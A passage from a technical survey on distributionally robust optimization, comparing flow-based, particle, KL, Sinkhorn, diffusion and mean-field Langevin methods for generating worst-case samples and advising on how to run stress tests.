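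In their tutorial, Cheng and colleagues describe a variant that combines particles with a flow. After the particles have stopped, one draws a straight path from each *x*ᵢ to its *v*ᵢ and trains a velocity field *u* to match the motion along these paths:

$$\min_u\int_0^1\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big\|u\big((1-t)x_i+tv_i,\,t\big)-(v_i-x_i)\big\|^2\,dt.$$

This is flow matching, a common way to train generative models, in which the paths usually run between noise and data. The loss is again a squared error, and training does not require simulating trajectories. An ODE solver is needed only after training, to move a new input along the learned field.

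Where several paths pass through the same point at the same time, minimising the squared error makes the field average their velocities. Under suitable regularity conditions, the flow still produces the right final distribution, but it may send an input to another input's destination. This does not happen with the best map, which is the gradient of a convex function, so its paths cannot meet on the way. Paths may cross if the particles have not finished moving or are on the wrong peaks.

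The tutorial works through this variant only for its linear loss, where the correct velocity is constant. In its portfolio example, the particles are the stressed scenarios, and no network learns the worst-case map.

| | FlowDRO | Matching loss | Flow matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network learns | a velocity | the destination | a velocity |
| It trains on | the penalised loss | pairs (*x*ᵢ, *v*ᵢ) | pairs (*x*ᵢ, *v*ᵢ) |
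| ODE solver during training | yes | no | no |
| Gradient of the tested system | at every update | only to move particles | only to move particles |
| Network evaluations per new sample | 4*SK* | 1 | at least one per solver step |

### When the best map jumps

All three methods produce continuous maps, so wherever the best map jumps, they send some inputs into the gap. In the periodic example with θ = 0, γ = 4 and data from N(0, 1), the gap runs from −2.47 to 2.47. If the slope of the map is at most 20, the map needs an interval of inputs about 0.25 wide to cross the gap, and that interval contains about 10 per cent of the data. The inputs that land near 0 have almost no loss, so a tester would find inputs that the system handles almost perfectly among the supposed worst cases.

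The squared error favours this because inputs just to the left and right of 0 have targets of −2.47 and 2.47, and a network that cannot separate them minimises the error by predicting their average, 0. With the slope limited to 20, the matching loss cannot fall below about 0.2. A matching loss that levels off while the particles' gradient norm keeps falling is therefore a warning sign, though a network that is too small would produce the same pattern.

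Training on the penalised loss does not pull the output towards the average. That loss has a local minimum at 0, so the gradient pushes the output away from 0 on either side. FlowDRO's map must still cross the gap somewhere, but it can move the crossing to a region with little data if the gain exceeds the extra transport.

Velocity fields have another advantage here, because an ODE compounds small differences. If the slope of a residual network's *R* is at most 5, the slope of the map is at most 6, and at least 32 per cent of the data end up in the gap. If the slope of a velocity field is at most 5, the slope of the map can reach e⁵, or about 148, and the share in the gap could in principle be as low as 1.3 per cent. *R* can have a large slope, but smooth units and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, both tend to keep it small.

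### From noise to a worst-case sample

A worst-case map needs ordinary inputs to act on. If real records are plentiful, a tester can apply the map to them. Otherwise, Xu and colleagues propose training a separate flow, $T_{\mathrm{gen}}$, that turns Gaussian noise into samples from *P*, and composing it with the worst-case map:

$$z\sim N(0,I)\;\longrightarrow\;x=T_{\mathrm{gen}}(z)\;\longrightarrow\;v=T_\varphi(x).$$

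To generate samples with a chosen class label, the method draws noise from a mixture of normal distributions with one component per class. For images, both flows may operate on the codes of an autoencoder, in which one network compresses an image into a short list of numbers and another, the decoder, reconstructs the image from that list. The decoder then turns *v* back into an image.

The worst-case map can magnify the generator's errors. If the generated distribution is a *W*₂ distance *e* from the real one, and the map stretches distances by at most a factor of *M*, the two worst-case distributions can be up to *Me* apart. With the quadratic loss from earlier sections, *M* is 2 at γ = 0.5 and 10 at γ = 0.9. With θ fixed, an error of 0.1 in the mean therefore grows to 0.2 or 1, respectively. A sample may then look extreme because of the generator's error.

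In the tutorial, Cheng and colleagues trained a generator by flow matching on 245,472 records of power outages around Atlanta. Each record gives the number of outages in each of ten counties at one moment. The generated records matched each county's distribution reasonably well and reproduced the main correlations between counties. Because the training treated the records as independent, the model can generate outages at a single moment in a storm but not how they change as the storm progresses. Cheng and colleagues did not add a worst-case map to the generator.

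Their portfolio example combines a generator with an adversary. The particles start as returns that a flow produced from noise in 100 solver steps. To get additional stressed returns, a tester has to draw new returns from the flow and run the ascent again. The image experiments in the 2023 and 2025 papers apply their maps to real images, so they test the map without the generator.

### FlowDRO against earlier solvers

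Xu and colleagues first compared FlowDRO with the hypothesis-testing solver on handwritten zeros and eights from MNIST. An autoencoder compressed each image from 784 pixels to 16 numbers, and both methods searched for worst-case distributions of these codes, using 200 or 500 training images. FlowDRO used three blocks with γ = 5. Xu and colleagues then tested a convolutional classifier, which had 99 per cent accuracy on ordinary test digits, on the decoded samples. For both sample sizes, the classifier had a higher loss and a lower accuracy on FlowDRO's samples than on the solver's, at the same or a smaller *W*₂ distance.

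This comparison favours FlowDRO because the two methods have different aims. FlowDRO maximises the loss of the classifier used to evaluate the result. The linear program ignores that classifier and maximises the overlap between the two classes, which makes them hard for any detector to separate. It also limits the mean distance moved instead of the mean squared distance. A comparison with ascent on each image separately would have been more informative. That method attacks the same classifier and, if it finds the best destination for every image, gives an upper bound on what any network can achieve.

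A second comparison, on robust training, does include the double loop of Sinha and colleagues. Both methods trained classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10, on two classes and on all ten, with γ = 5. On MNIST, Xu and colleagues adjusted the inner loop of the Sinha method so that both methods took the same time to train on one graphics processor. They then attacked the test images with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps on an image and pulls it back whenever the change exceeds a limit.

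When the attack's norm was less than about a fifth of the image's, FlowDRO's classifiers made slightly fewer errors in all but one case, a two-class CIFAR-10 problem. For larger attacks their advantage was clear. This result is plausible, since Sinha and colleagues had found their own method weak against large attacks. But it doesn't establish that the flow is the reason, because two imperfect adversaries with the same γ can move the data by different distances, and a classifier trained against larger shifts should withstand larger attacks.

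### CIFAR-10 and pointwise attacks

FlowDRO's most striking results come from an attack on VGG-16, an image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues trained three blocks with γ = 10 on autoencoder codes of 192 numbers and applied the map to test images. For comparison, they ran PGD twice on each image, first limiting the Euclidean length of the change (ℓ₂) and then the change in any single pixel (ℓ∞). They set all the attacks to the same mean squared change in the image.

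| Test images | Average loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.03 | 87.0% |
| After FlowDRO | 32.32 | 24.2% |
| After PGD, ℓ₂ limit | 6.22 | 61.4% |
| After PGD, ℓ∞ limit | 10.51 | 41.6% |

Accuracy is safer to rely on here than loss. Assigning equal probability to all ten classes would give a cross-entropy of 2.30, so a loss of 2.03 at 87 per cent accuracy means either that the classifier is very overconfident when it is wrong or that the losses are on another scale.

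The PGD results look weak for their budget. An ℓ∞ attack usually changes most pixels by the maximum allowed, so its changes have similar ℓ₂ norms across images. An ℓ₂ attack with the same average norm could then make roughly the same changes, and a well-run one should reduce accuracy about as much or more. Here the ℓ₂ attack left accuracy 20 points higher than the ℓ∞ attack did, which suggests that it stopped well short of its best result. Xu and colleagues don't report the number or size of its steps.

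Some of FlowDRO's effect may also come from the autoencoder. FlowDRO's samples pass through a decoder, which loses detail, and Xu and colleagues do not give the classifier's accuracy on images that were only compressed and reconstructed. Without that figure, readers cannot tell how much of the fall in accuracy from 87 to 24 per cent comes from the map and how much from reconstruction.

PGD leaves the content of an image unchanged, while FlowDRO changes visible features of the object. This is expected from a search over codes, since a small change in the code alters the whole image coherently. Changing the object's features also makes it harder to know whether the original label still applies.

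### What the map does to digits

In another MNIST experiment, Xu and colleagues trained three blocks with γ = 1 on 16-number codes, against LeNet, an early convolutional network for digits. In a two-dimensional plot of the codes, the map mostly moved digits at the edge of one cluster towards the edge of a neighbouring one. These moves are short and raise the loss sharply, so the penalised objective favours them. In the images, most of the visible change was in the strokes of the digit rather than the background.

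Data curators often protect privacy by adding random noise to what they release. Xu and colleagues also tried replacing this noise with the same worst-case map. They compared the two at the same average change to the data, using a classifier as the attacker. In a harder variant, the released picture was the average of nine digits from nine different classes, and the classifier had to name the missing class. In both tests, the classifier made more errors after the worst-case map than after Gaussian or Laplace noise.

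The comparison illustrates how much more a directed change achieves than a random one of the same size. The map could turn a 0 into an 8, while the noise only blurred it. This is not evidence of formal privacy, because the map targeted one known classifier and another snooper might use a different one. Xu and colleagues leave open how to make the method satisfy a formal privacy criterion.

### The 2025 image experiments

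Cheng and colleagues tested the matching network on the same two datasets, with θ training at the same time:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Images for training the autoencoder | 60,000 | 50,000 |
| Numbers per code | 32 | 256 |
| Images in the minimax problem | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Step size for particles and θ | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Momentum | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Particles per batch | 500 | 500 |
| Images per network step | 50 | 100 |
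| Batches | 20,000 | 20,000 |

In this run, each particle moved 10,000 times on MNIST and 5,000 times on CIFAR-10, while the network took 200,000 and 100,000 steps. The classifier was a small network that took the codes directly as input and started from weights that Cheng and colleagues had trained on the full dataset. One transport network was used for all ten classes and received the class label as an extra input, so a moved code kept its original label.

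The matching loss on MNIST fell steadily after a short warm-up, at about the same pace as the particles' gradient norm. This supports training the network while the particles are still moving. Training also converged with other step sizes and produced similar maps. The CIFAR-10 curves were much the same.

A low matching loss on the training images is weaker evidence of generalisation on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. The layer sizes that Cheng and colleagues give imply that the MNIST network has about 13,000 weights and has to reproduce 32,000 particle coordinates, so it cannot simply store them all. The CIFAR-10 network has about 790,000 weights for 512,000 coordinates, which is enough to memorise them, so only its behaviour on new images can show whether it has learned a general rule.

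The evidence about new images is visual. Cheng and colleagues applied the network to test images and decoded a series of points between each original code and its destination. The digits gradually turned into other digits, and the CIFAR-10 objects changed in recognisable ways. As a check on MNIST, they found the training image closest to each test image and compared the path of its particle with the path that the network gave the test image. The paths looked alike, which suggests that the network extends the map smoothly to nearby inputs.

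For each of five classes, the MNIST panel shows the test image whose pixels changed most, so it illustrates the strongest effects rather than typical ones. The predicted labels come from the initial classifier, whereas the particles had adapted to a classifier that was changing throughout the run. The errors therefore show that the samples fool the initial classifier, but not how the robustly trained one performs on them. The classifier also takes codes as input, so an error on a moved code may not persist if the code is decoded into an image and encoded again.

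Cheng and colleagues report no worst-case loss on held-out images and no comparison with another generator. The loss would be easy to compute. With θ frozen at its final value, the penalised objective is an average over inputs, so one can evaluate it for the network's output on test images and again after running particle ascent from the same images. The difference would measure how far the network falls short of a separate search for each image. Running a further ascent from the network's output would also show whether the network had found higher local maxima than the particles did, which cannot be seen from the nearest-neighbour pictures.

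## Other ways to compute a worst-case distribution

A transport map can represent a worst-case distribution, and squared distance can penalise departures from the data. Other methods change the representation, the penalty or both, which affects which inputs the adversary can reach and what can be proved about the result.

### Moving the distribution in steps

Zhu, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Iterative Algorithms in Continuous Probability Spaces*, keep the objective of Cheng and colleagues but treat the distribution itself as the variable. With θ fixed, each step solves

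$$Q_{k+1}=\underset{Q}{\operatorname{argmax}}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{v\sim Q}\,\ell(\theta,v)-\frac1{2\gamma}W_2(P,Q)^2-\frac1{2s}W_2(Q,Q_k)^2\Big\}.$$

The first penalty keeps *Q* close to the data, and the second keeps it close to the previous distribution, so a small *s* means a short step. This is called a Jordan–Kinderlehrer–Otto (JKO) step, after the three mathematicians who used such steps in 1998 to describe diffusion as steepest descent over distributions.

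For *P* = N(0, 1), the loss ½*v*² and γ = 0.5, the worst case is N(0, 4), which has standard deviation 2. With *s* = 1, the JKO steps raise the standard deviation from 1 to 1.5, then 1.75, then 1.875, halving the gap to 2 each time.

The implementation still optimises over a map and computes the same proximal step as the one-sided method of Cheng and colleagues, using either particles or a neural network. In more than one dimension, a single map may not be the optimal route from both *P* and *Q*ₖ, so this version can penalise a move more than the exact step does. For a related reason, the theory needs a modification, because the squared *W*₂ distance to *P* is not strongly convex along the shortest paths between distributions. Zhu and colleagues therefore use paths that mix the optimal maps from one fixed base distribution. The squared distance is strongly convex along the paths built from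 *P*.

When γ is below 1/ρ, where ρ is again the greatest upward curvature of the loss in *v*, the steps converge exponentially to the worst-case distribution for the fixed θ, up to an error. This error depends on how accurately the program solves each step. For smooth losses and unconstrained θ, alternating one JKO step with one gradient step in θ reaches tolerance ε in *O*(ε⁻²) steps of each kind. This count excludes the network updates within each JKO step, of which there may be many.

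The theorem also requires *s* to exceed 36/(1/γ − ρ). In the example, that means *s* > 36, so a single step covers more than 97 per cent of the gap. The guarantee applies only to steps that nearly solve the whole problem, although the extra penalty was meant to keep steps short.

Zhu and colleagues tested the short steps on two classes of points in the plane. One class followed a standard normal distribution, and the other formed 25 tight clusters on a grid. The adversary moved only the first class, with γ = 50 and *s* = 5, although the theorem would require *s* above 1,800. The extra penalty still helped. After the same number of network updates, the classifier's gradient norm was between 0.085 and 0.107 with the penalty and between 0.53 and 1.61 without it. The moved points also looked more like those from direct particle optimisation.

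A second experiment tested whether a neural map can replace particles. A fixed vision transformer turned CIFAR-10 images into feature vectors, and the adversary moved those vectors while a classifier trained on them. Classifiers trained against the neural map alone were consistently less robust than those trained against particles. When the map only supplied the starting point for L-BFGS, a memory-saving version of BFGS, accuracy under attack came within 0.7 percentage points of the particle methods, and the better start reduced the number of L-BFGS iterations. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the map was most useful here as a warm start.

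This is direct evidence against relying on a neural map in high dimensions. However, the experiment trained the network on the penalised loss, as FlowDRO does, so it gives little evidence about a network that learns from finished particles. It also measured the robustness of the resulting classifiers, while a tester with a frozen system cares more about the samples.

### A price on likelihood ratios

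KL-penalised DRO replaces the transport cost by a price on changing probabilities:

$$\max_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_{v\sim Q}\,\ell(\theta,v)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\big\},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_{v\sim Q}\log\frac{dQ}{dP}(v).$$

This problem has an exact solution. Let *Z* be the average of $e^{\ell/\lambda}$ under *P*, and let *Q*\* be the distribution that multiplies the probability of each input by $e^{\ell/\lambda}/Z$. Substituting ℓ = λ log(*dQ*\*/*dP*) + λ log *Z* turns the objective into

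$$\lambda\log Z-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*).$$

KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so *Q*\* is the unique worst case whenever *Z* and the expected loss under *Q*\* are both finite. This holds however many peaks the loss has. The method needs only one loss evaluation per data point and no gradients, so it works on a system that returns only a score.

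For *P* = N(0, 1) and the loss ½*v*², the density of *Q*\* is proportional to

$$e^{-v^2/2}\,e^{v^2/(2\lambda)}=e^{-\frac12(1-1/\lambda)v^2},$$

which is a normal density with variance λ/(λ − 1) for λ > 1. At λ = 4/3 the variance is 4. The KL adversary therefore chooses N(0, 4), the same distribution that the transport adversary chooses at γ = 0.5.

The agreement disappears on a finite sample. Suppose that the data are the five points −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, each with probability 20 per cent. The KL adversary changes their probabilities, and the transport adversary changes their positions:

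| Data point | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the KL penalty | 34.8% | 11.3% | 7.8% | 11.3% | 34.8% |
| Position under the transport penalty | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The average loss rises from 1 to 1.51 under the KL penalty and to 4 under the transport penalty. Whatever the value of λ, the average loss under the KL penalty cannot exceed 2, the highest loss in the sample.

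More data help slowly. Among 1,000 draws from N(0, 1), the most extreme typically lies about 3.4 from zero, and 9 per cent of N(0, 4) lies further out. The weights $e^{3x^2/8}$ also have infinite variance, so a few points dominate. The most extreme of the 1,000 typically receives about 4 per cent of the probability, and resampling according to the weights would select it repeatedly.

A finite sample can also hide the fact that the population problem has no solution. When λ ≤ 1, no worst-case distribution exists, but the weights on a finite list of points always have a finite sum, so the program returns an answer without warning.

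Even with the full normal distribution, the two methods agree only when the prediction is 0. If θ = 1, the loss is ½(*v* − 1)², and transport at γ = 0.5 gives N(−1, 4), while the KL penalty at λ = 4/3 gives N(−3, 4). The KL adversary shifts the mean three times as far because inputs far to the left of the prediction have both a high loss and some probability under *P*.

The exponential weights are well established. *Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization with Causal and Continuous Structure* (2026) credits them to Hu and Hong (2013), and *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) uses them to make a classifier concentrate on its most serious mistakes. Some divergences related to KL put only a finite penalty on inputs outside the sample. According to *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory* (2023), the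 adversary can then add such inputs, but only where the loss is highest overall. These inputs need not resemble any recorded one.

### A cloud around each sample

Sinkhorn DRO combines moving with reweighting. Wang, Gao and Xie (2021), in *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, start from the transport cost and add an entropy term that penalises couplings for sending each input to too narrow a set of destinations. In the notation used here, with σ² for the weight of that term (the literature writes ε), the discrepancy is

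$$S(P,Q)=\inf_{\pi\in\Pi(P,Q)}\mathbb{E}_{(x,v)\sim\pi}\Big[\tfrac12\|x-v\|^2+\sigma^2\log\frac{d\pi(x,v)}{dP(x)\,dv}\Big].$$

If the adversary pays *S*/γ, each input *x* spreads into a distribution with density

$$q_x(v)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\frac{\gamma}{\sigma^2}\,\ell(\theta,v)-\frac{\|v-x\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

This is a normal distribution with variance σ² centred at *x*, reweighted by the KL rule with λ = σ²/γ. The worst-case distribution is the average of these reweighted distributions over the data, and it has a density everywhere even if the data are a list of points. As σ² shrinks to zero, each reweighted distribution concentrates on the best destination under the transport penalty.

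For the loss ½*v*² and γ = 0.5, an input *x* becomes the distribution N(2*x*, 2σ²), whose mean is the point to which the transport map would send *x*. The distribution N(0, 1) becomes N(0, 4 + 2σ²).

The cloud also removes the jump from −2.47 to 2.47 that caused problems for the neural maps under the periodic loss at γ = 4. With σ² = 1, an input at 0 splits its probability evenly between humps near the two values, and an input at 0.1 puts about 60 per cent on the right-hand hump. The density at each peak is about 59 times the density at 0, so few samples land between the humps.

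Each data point keeps its original share of the probability, since only the cloud around it changes. An adversary with a plain KL penalty could also shift weight from one cloud to another. Wang and colleagues use this relation to show that, with matching budgets, the Sinkhorn worst-case loss never exceeds the KL worst-case loss around the data smoothed with normal noise.

Sinkhorn DRO computes the worst-case value by averaging over the cloud, so it doesn't have to search for a maximum. But the average is inside a logarithm, so a gradient estimated from a small sample is biased. Wang and colleagues handle this bias with a stochastic algorithm. When the loss is convex in θ, the algorithm finds a solution within δ of the best using about δ⁻² samples, which is close to what ordinary training needs. In their experiments on inventory, portfolios and image classification, Sinkhorn DRO performed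 better on new data and ran faster than ordinary training, Wasserstein DRO and KL DRO.

Drawing the samples is harder. *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* uses Langevin dynamics, which is gradient ascent with random noise in every step:

$$v\;\leftarrow\;v+\eta\Big(\partial_v\ell(\theta,v)-\frac{v-x}{\gamma}\Big)+\sqrt{\frac{2\eta\sigma^2}{\gamma}}\;\xi,\qquad \xi\sim N(0,I).$$

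Without the noise, this is the particle update for a frozen system. The noise lets a particle leave a low peak, and with enough small steps the distribution of its position is close to *q*ₓ. The proof requires a log-Sobolev inequality, which is roughly the analogue for distributions of the PL condition for points. The inequality holds for any bounded loss, but its constant can be tiny, and the number of steps in the guarantee grows at least as fast as the inverse of the constant. For the periodic loss with γ = 4 and σ² = 1, the paper's formula gives a constant of about 10⁻¹⁴.

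Here the bound is far too pessimistic, because a particle can easily cross the valley when the peak-to-valley ratio is 59. At σ² = 0.1 the ratio is about 5 × 10¹⁷, and a particle would practically never change sides, so a small σ² brings back the problem of local peaks.

When θ is trained at the same time, the double-loop version needs about ε⁻⁶ gradient evaluations to reach tolerance ε. The introduction gives ε⁻⁴ for the single-loop version, but the step sizes in its theorem also give ε⁻⁶. That theorem also assumes infinitely many particles for every data point.

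Sinkhorn classifiers withstood PGD attacks better than Wasserstein DRO classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, σ² = 0.1 worked best against small attacks and σ² = 1 against larger ones. On CIFAR-10, the Sinkhorn classifier with σ² = 0.01 beat the Wasserstein classifier, but with σ² = 1 its accuracy on clean images fell to 10 per cent, the same as random guessing among ten classes.

The number of pixels helps to explain the collapse. Where the loss is flat, the cloud adds noise of variance σ² to every coordinate, so in *d* dimensions a sample moves by about σ√*d* even when this doesn't help the adversary. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so with σ² = 1 the distance is about 55. Wang and colleagues argue that a smooth worst case is more realistic than a list of points, and this is often true for demand figures or fund returns. But independent noise in every pixel makes an image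 less realistic, so it would be more natural to run the method on an autoencoder's codes.

### Searching among diffusion models

A diffusion model generates data by starting from noise and removing it in small steps, guided by a neural network. Wen and Yang (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling*, let the adversary choose the network's weights ψ:

$$\min_\theta\max_\psi\;\mathbb{E}_{v\sim Q_\psi}\,\ell(\theta,v)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\psi)\le b.$$

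*J* is the usual training loss of a diffusion model, which measures how well the network removes noise from real data. The adversary can therefore pick any model that denoises the data almost as well as an ordinary one. *3D-Learning* (2026) uses the same set to train predictors based on the quality of the decisions their forecasts lead to.

Wen and Yang solve the inner problem with reinforcement learning. They treat the denoising steps as a sequence of actions and the loss of the final sample as the reward, and they increase the penalty weight on *J* whenever *J* exceeds the budget. The tested system therefore needs to supply only a loss, as with the KL penalty. This takes much more computation, because every update requires complete samples from the diffusion model. Letting the adversary adjust only the last few denoising steps reduces the computation.

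A bound on *J* also bounds KL(*P* ‖ *Q*), whereas KL DRO bounds KL(*Q* ‖ *P*). KL(*Q* ‖ *P*) is infinite if *Q* puts probability where *P* has none. KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) can still be finite in that case, and is infinite only if *Q* leaves out part of *P*. The adversary can therefore generate inputs outside the data, and Wen and Yang argue that the bound keeps these inputs consistent with the data.

The bound is weaker than it sounds, because the budget *b* does not tell a tester the maximum shift. For example, *Q* could keep 90 per cent of *P* and put the other 10 per cent anywhere. Its density would be at least 0.9 times that of *P* everywhere, so KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) would be at most −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, however far away the new inputs were. With the loss ½*v*² and the new inputs at *v* = 100, the expected loss would be about 500. If the network is flexible enough to represent this mixture, its score-matching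 loss stays within the same limit, apart from a constant. So if the samples look realistic, that must be partly because the network and the search are limited.

The convergence theorems leave a similar gap. For a fixed θ, the error of the inner search falls as 1/√*K* after *K* updates of the multiplier on *J*. The bound does not account for the reinforcement-learning search getting stuck, which is possible because it searches over the weights of a neural network. If the inner search is accurate, θ approaches a stationary point as the numbers of outer steps and generated samples grow.

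Wen and Yang compared the diffusion method with KL and Wasserstein DRO on renewable-energy forecasting, using test data from other regions and years. Ordinary training had an average squared error of 0.0450. Wasserstein DRO reduced it to 0.0342, KL DRO to 0.0288 and the diffusion method to 0.0163. The highest error on any test set was 0.0509 for the diffusion method, compared with 0.0831 for KL DRO and 0.0879 for Wasserstein DRO. The generated distributions therefore seem to have been useful for training, but the samples weren't necessarily close to the worst case for any particular model. A milder but more realistic adversary might even produce better forecasts.

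### When both players are distributions

Mean-field Langevin methods let the designer randomise too. In *Convergence of Mean-Field Langevin Stochastic Descent-Ascent for Distributional Minimax Optimization*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) study the game

$$\min_\mu\max_Q\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu,\,v\sim Q}\,\ell(\theta,v)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,N(0,I))-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,N(0,I))\Big\},$$

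along with more general payoffs. The designer picks a distribution μ over models, and each player pays for departing from a standard normal distribution.

Randomising removes the dependence on who moves first. In the periodic game with all data at 0 and γ = 4, the value was 1.02 when the designer moved first and 0.69 when the adversary did. A designer who chooses θ = 1.17 or θ = −1.17 with equal probability can hold the adversary to 0.69 even when moving first. The payoff is convex in the designer's distribution and concave in the adversary's, whatever the shape of the loss, and the KL terms make the equilibrium unique.

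The algorithm represents μ and *Q* by particles and alternates noisy gradient steps, downhill for μ and uphill for *Q*. Liu and colleagues prove that the final distributions come within ε of the equilibrium after about (1/ε) log(1/ε) iterations, even with noisy gradients. This guarantee is stronger than convergence to a stationary point, but it requires a payoff with bounded derivatives, which excludes the quadratic loss. It again depends on a log-Sobolev constant, which is $e^{-2G/\lambda}$ if the loss never exceeds *G* in absolute value. For the periodic loss and λ = 0.1, this is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, and the theorem requires the designer's steps to shrink in the same proportion.

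*Symmetric Mean-field Langevin Dynamics for Distributional Minimax Problems* (2023) had called the convergence of plain descent-ascent an open problem and proposed variants that average past gradients or use an inner loop. Liu and colleagues answer the question for infinitely many particles when descent and ascent run at different speeds, but leave equal speeds and finite numbers of particles open. *Local Exponential Stability of Mean-Field Langevin Descent–Ascent* (2026) addresses the equal-speed case for starting points near the equilibrium. *On the Convergence of Min-Max Langevin Dynamics and Algorithm* (Cai et al., 2025) proves convergence for a finite number of particles, up to a bias that depends on the step size and the number of particles.

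For a stress test, the main weakness is that the penalty doesn't depend on any data. If the designer's choice is held fixed, the adversary's best response is the standard normal distribution reweighted by $e^{\ell/\lambda}$, which is the KL solution with N(0, *I*) in place of *P*. The theory extends to other references whose log-density curves downward everywhere, but data with well-separated clusters, such as images of ten kinds of object, don't meet that condition. The particles also don't correspond to particular records, so a tester cannot compare an input before and after the change.

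### How the methods compare

The existing experiments cover only a few pairs of methods and mostly evaluate the trained model. None of these papers compares the matching network of Cheng and colleagues with a KL, Sinkhorn, diffusion or mean-field Langevin method, and Liu and colleagues report no experiments. To compare the methods for stress testing, testers would fix one system and measure its loss on fresh samples from each method. They would still have to agree on a distance, since a KL penalty and a transport penalty rank the same shifts differently.

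| Method | Representation of the worst case | Reaches unseen inputs | Draws fresh samples | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDA with a matching network | Particles, then a neural map | Yes | Yes, by applying the map to new data | Stationary point for the particles, under conditions; none for the network |
| JKO steps (Zhu and colleagues) | A distribution, computed as a map or particles | Yes | Yes, if a network learns the map | Worst case for fixed θ and stationary θ, for small γ and accurate steps |
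| KL penalty | Weights on the data points | No, unless the reference is a fitted density | Only repeats of recorded points | Exact worst case for fixed θ |
| Sinkhorn penalty (Wang and colleagues) | A reweighted cloud around each data point | Yes | Yes, by a Langevin run | Near-optimal θ for convex losses; samples approach the worst case, possibly very slowly |
| Diffusion sets (Wen and Yang) | Weights of a diffusion model | Yes | Yes, by running the model | Stationary θ, if the inner search succeeds |
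| Mean-field Langevin (Liu and colleagues) | Particles for both players | Yes, but with no tie to the data | Yes, by further noisy steps | Unique equilibrium, with infinitely many particles |

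## Running and judging a stress test

A stress test yields a set of samples and an average loss, and both depend on choices the tester makes before the search begins. One choice is the loss ℓ, which defines failure. A standard loss can direct the search to inputs the model already gets wrong. For example, the cross-entropy loss of a two-class classifier is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where the margin *m* is positive when the answer is right. Its slope in *m* has magnitude 0.95 at *m* = −3, where the classifier is confidently wrong, but only 0.05 at *m* = 3. If the margin responds equally to changes in both inputs, an adversary with a small γ moves the input that already fails about twenty times as far as the other. The average loss can then rise without any new errors, so a tester should also report the error rate and count the inputs that went from right to wrong.

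*Assured autonomy* (2025), a paper on how operations research can make AI systems safer, recommends starting a stress test by defining the "mission loss" (the harm that matters in operation) and the conditions the system must never violate. The tester then lists plausible kinds of shift and picks a way to measure distance. The remaining steps are to set the size of the shift using past periods of stress, tune the trade-off between caution and performance, and decide what happens if the live system exceeds the robust bound.

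To test an existing system, the tester has to keep θ frozen, because a joint run produces samples for the final trained model instead. To find out whether robust training helped, the tester can freeze both the ordinary model and the robust one and run a new adversary against each, with the same displacement.

### The space in which distance is measured

Squared distance depends on the units of each feature. Suppose the loss is linear in one feature, a length. Switching from metres to centimetres multiplies the coordinate by 100 and divides the gradient by 100, so the adversary moves the length only one ten-thousandth as far. In a table that mixes ages, incomes and blood pressures, the choice of units can therefore determine which feature the adversary attacks.

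Rescaling every feature by its own spread is the common remedy, but the choice of scale affects how far the adversary moves each feature. In their tutorial's portfolio example, Cheng and colleagues divide the returns of all six funds by one number, the average absolute daily return. The adversary then moves two funds with equal portfolio weights by the same amount, even if one holds bonds and the other emerging-market shares. If they had divided each fund's returns by its own volatility, a fund twice as volatile as another with the same weight would have moved four times as far.

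Neither version takes account of correlation. A fund with zero weight in the portfolio stays where it is, even if it normally falls with the others. A tester can correct this by pricing displacement with the inverse of the data's covariance matrix Σ:

$$\frac{1}{2\gamma}(v-x)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(v-x).$$

The best move changes from γ∂ᵥℓ to γΣ∂ᵥℓ. For a portfolio with weights *w*, whose loss gradient points along −*w*, every scenario moves in the direction −Σ*w*. If returns are normal, this is how the funds move on average on days when the portfolio does badly.

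Some coordinates shouldn't move at all. Sinha and colleagues prevent label changes by giving them an infinite transport cost, and they note that the same method can restrict the adversary to a small region of an image.

For images, Cheng and colleagues measure distance between the codes of a variational autoencoder, which learns codes that vary smoothly. They argue that Euclidean distance is more meaningful between codes than between pixels. However, the units of δ are then specific to the autoencoder, so laboratories with different autoencoders cannot compare their radii. The adversary also cannot reach images that the decoder cannot produce. If the decoder smooths away sensor noise, for example, the test will not find failures that sensor noise causes.

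When the data are plain numbers, the radius can be read in the same units as the data. *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) studies clinical trials that supplement their own patients with outside records. It shows that, for a continuous outcome, the largest change in the mean over a Wasserstein-1 ball equals the ball's radius. If the outcome is blood pressure, a radius of 5 allows the mean to change by up to 5 units. The same limit holds for *W*₂, because the mean displacement never exceeds the root-mean-square displacement.

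### Choosing γ

The same γ produces different shifts for different losses, so it is easier to choose a radius δ first. The tester can then find the matching γ by trial, raising it when the measured displacement is below δ and lowering it when the displacement is above δ.

Past shifts are the most natural guide to δ. *Assured autonomy* recommends calibrating the size on "historical stress windows", so an electricity company might measure the distance between data from ordinary days and data from storm days. But with many variables, sampling noise can be larger than the shift being measured. Two samples of 1,000 points from the same 32-dimensional standard normal distribution are at least about 5 apart in *W*₂, because even the nearest point in the other sample is typically that far away. A real shift of half a standard deviation in every coordinate moves the distribution only 2.8.

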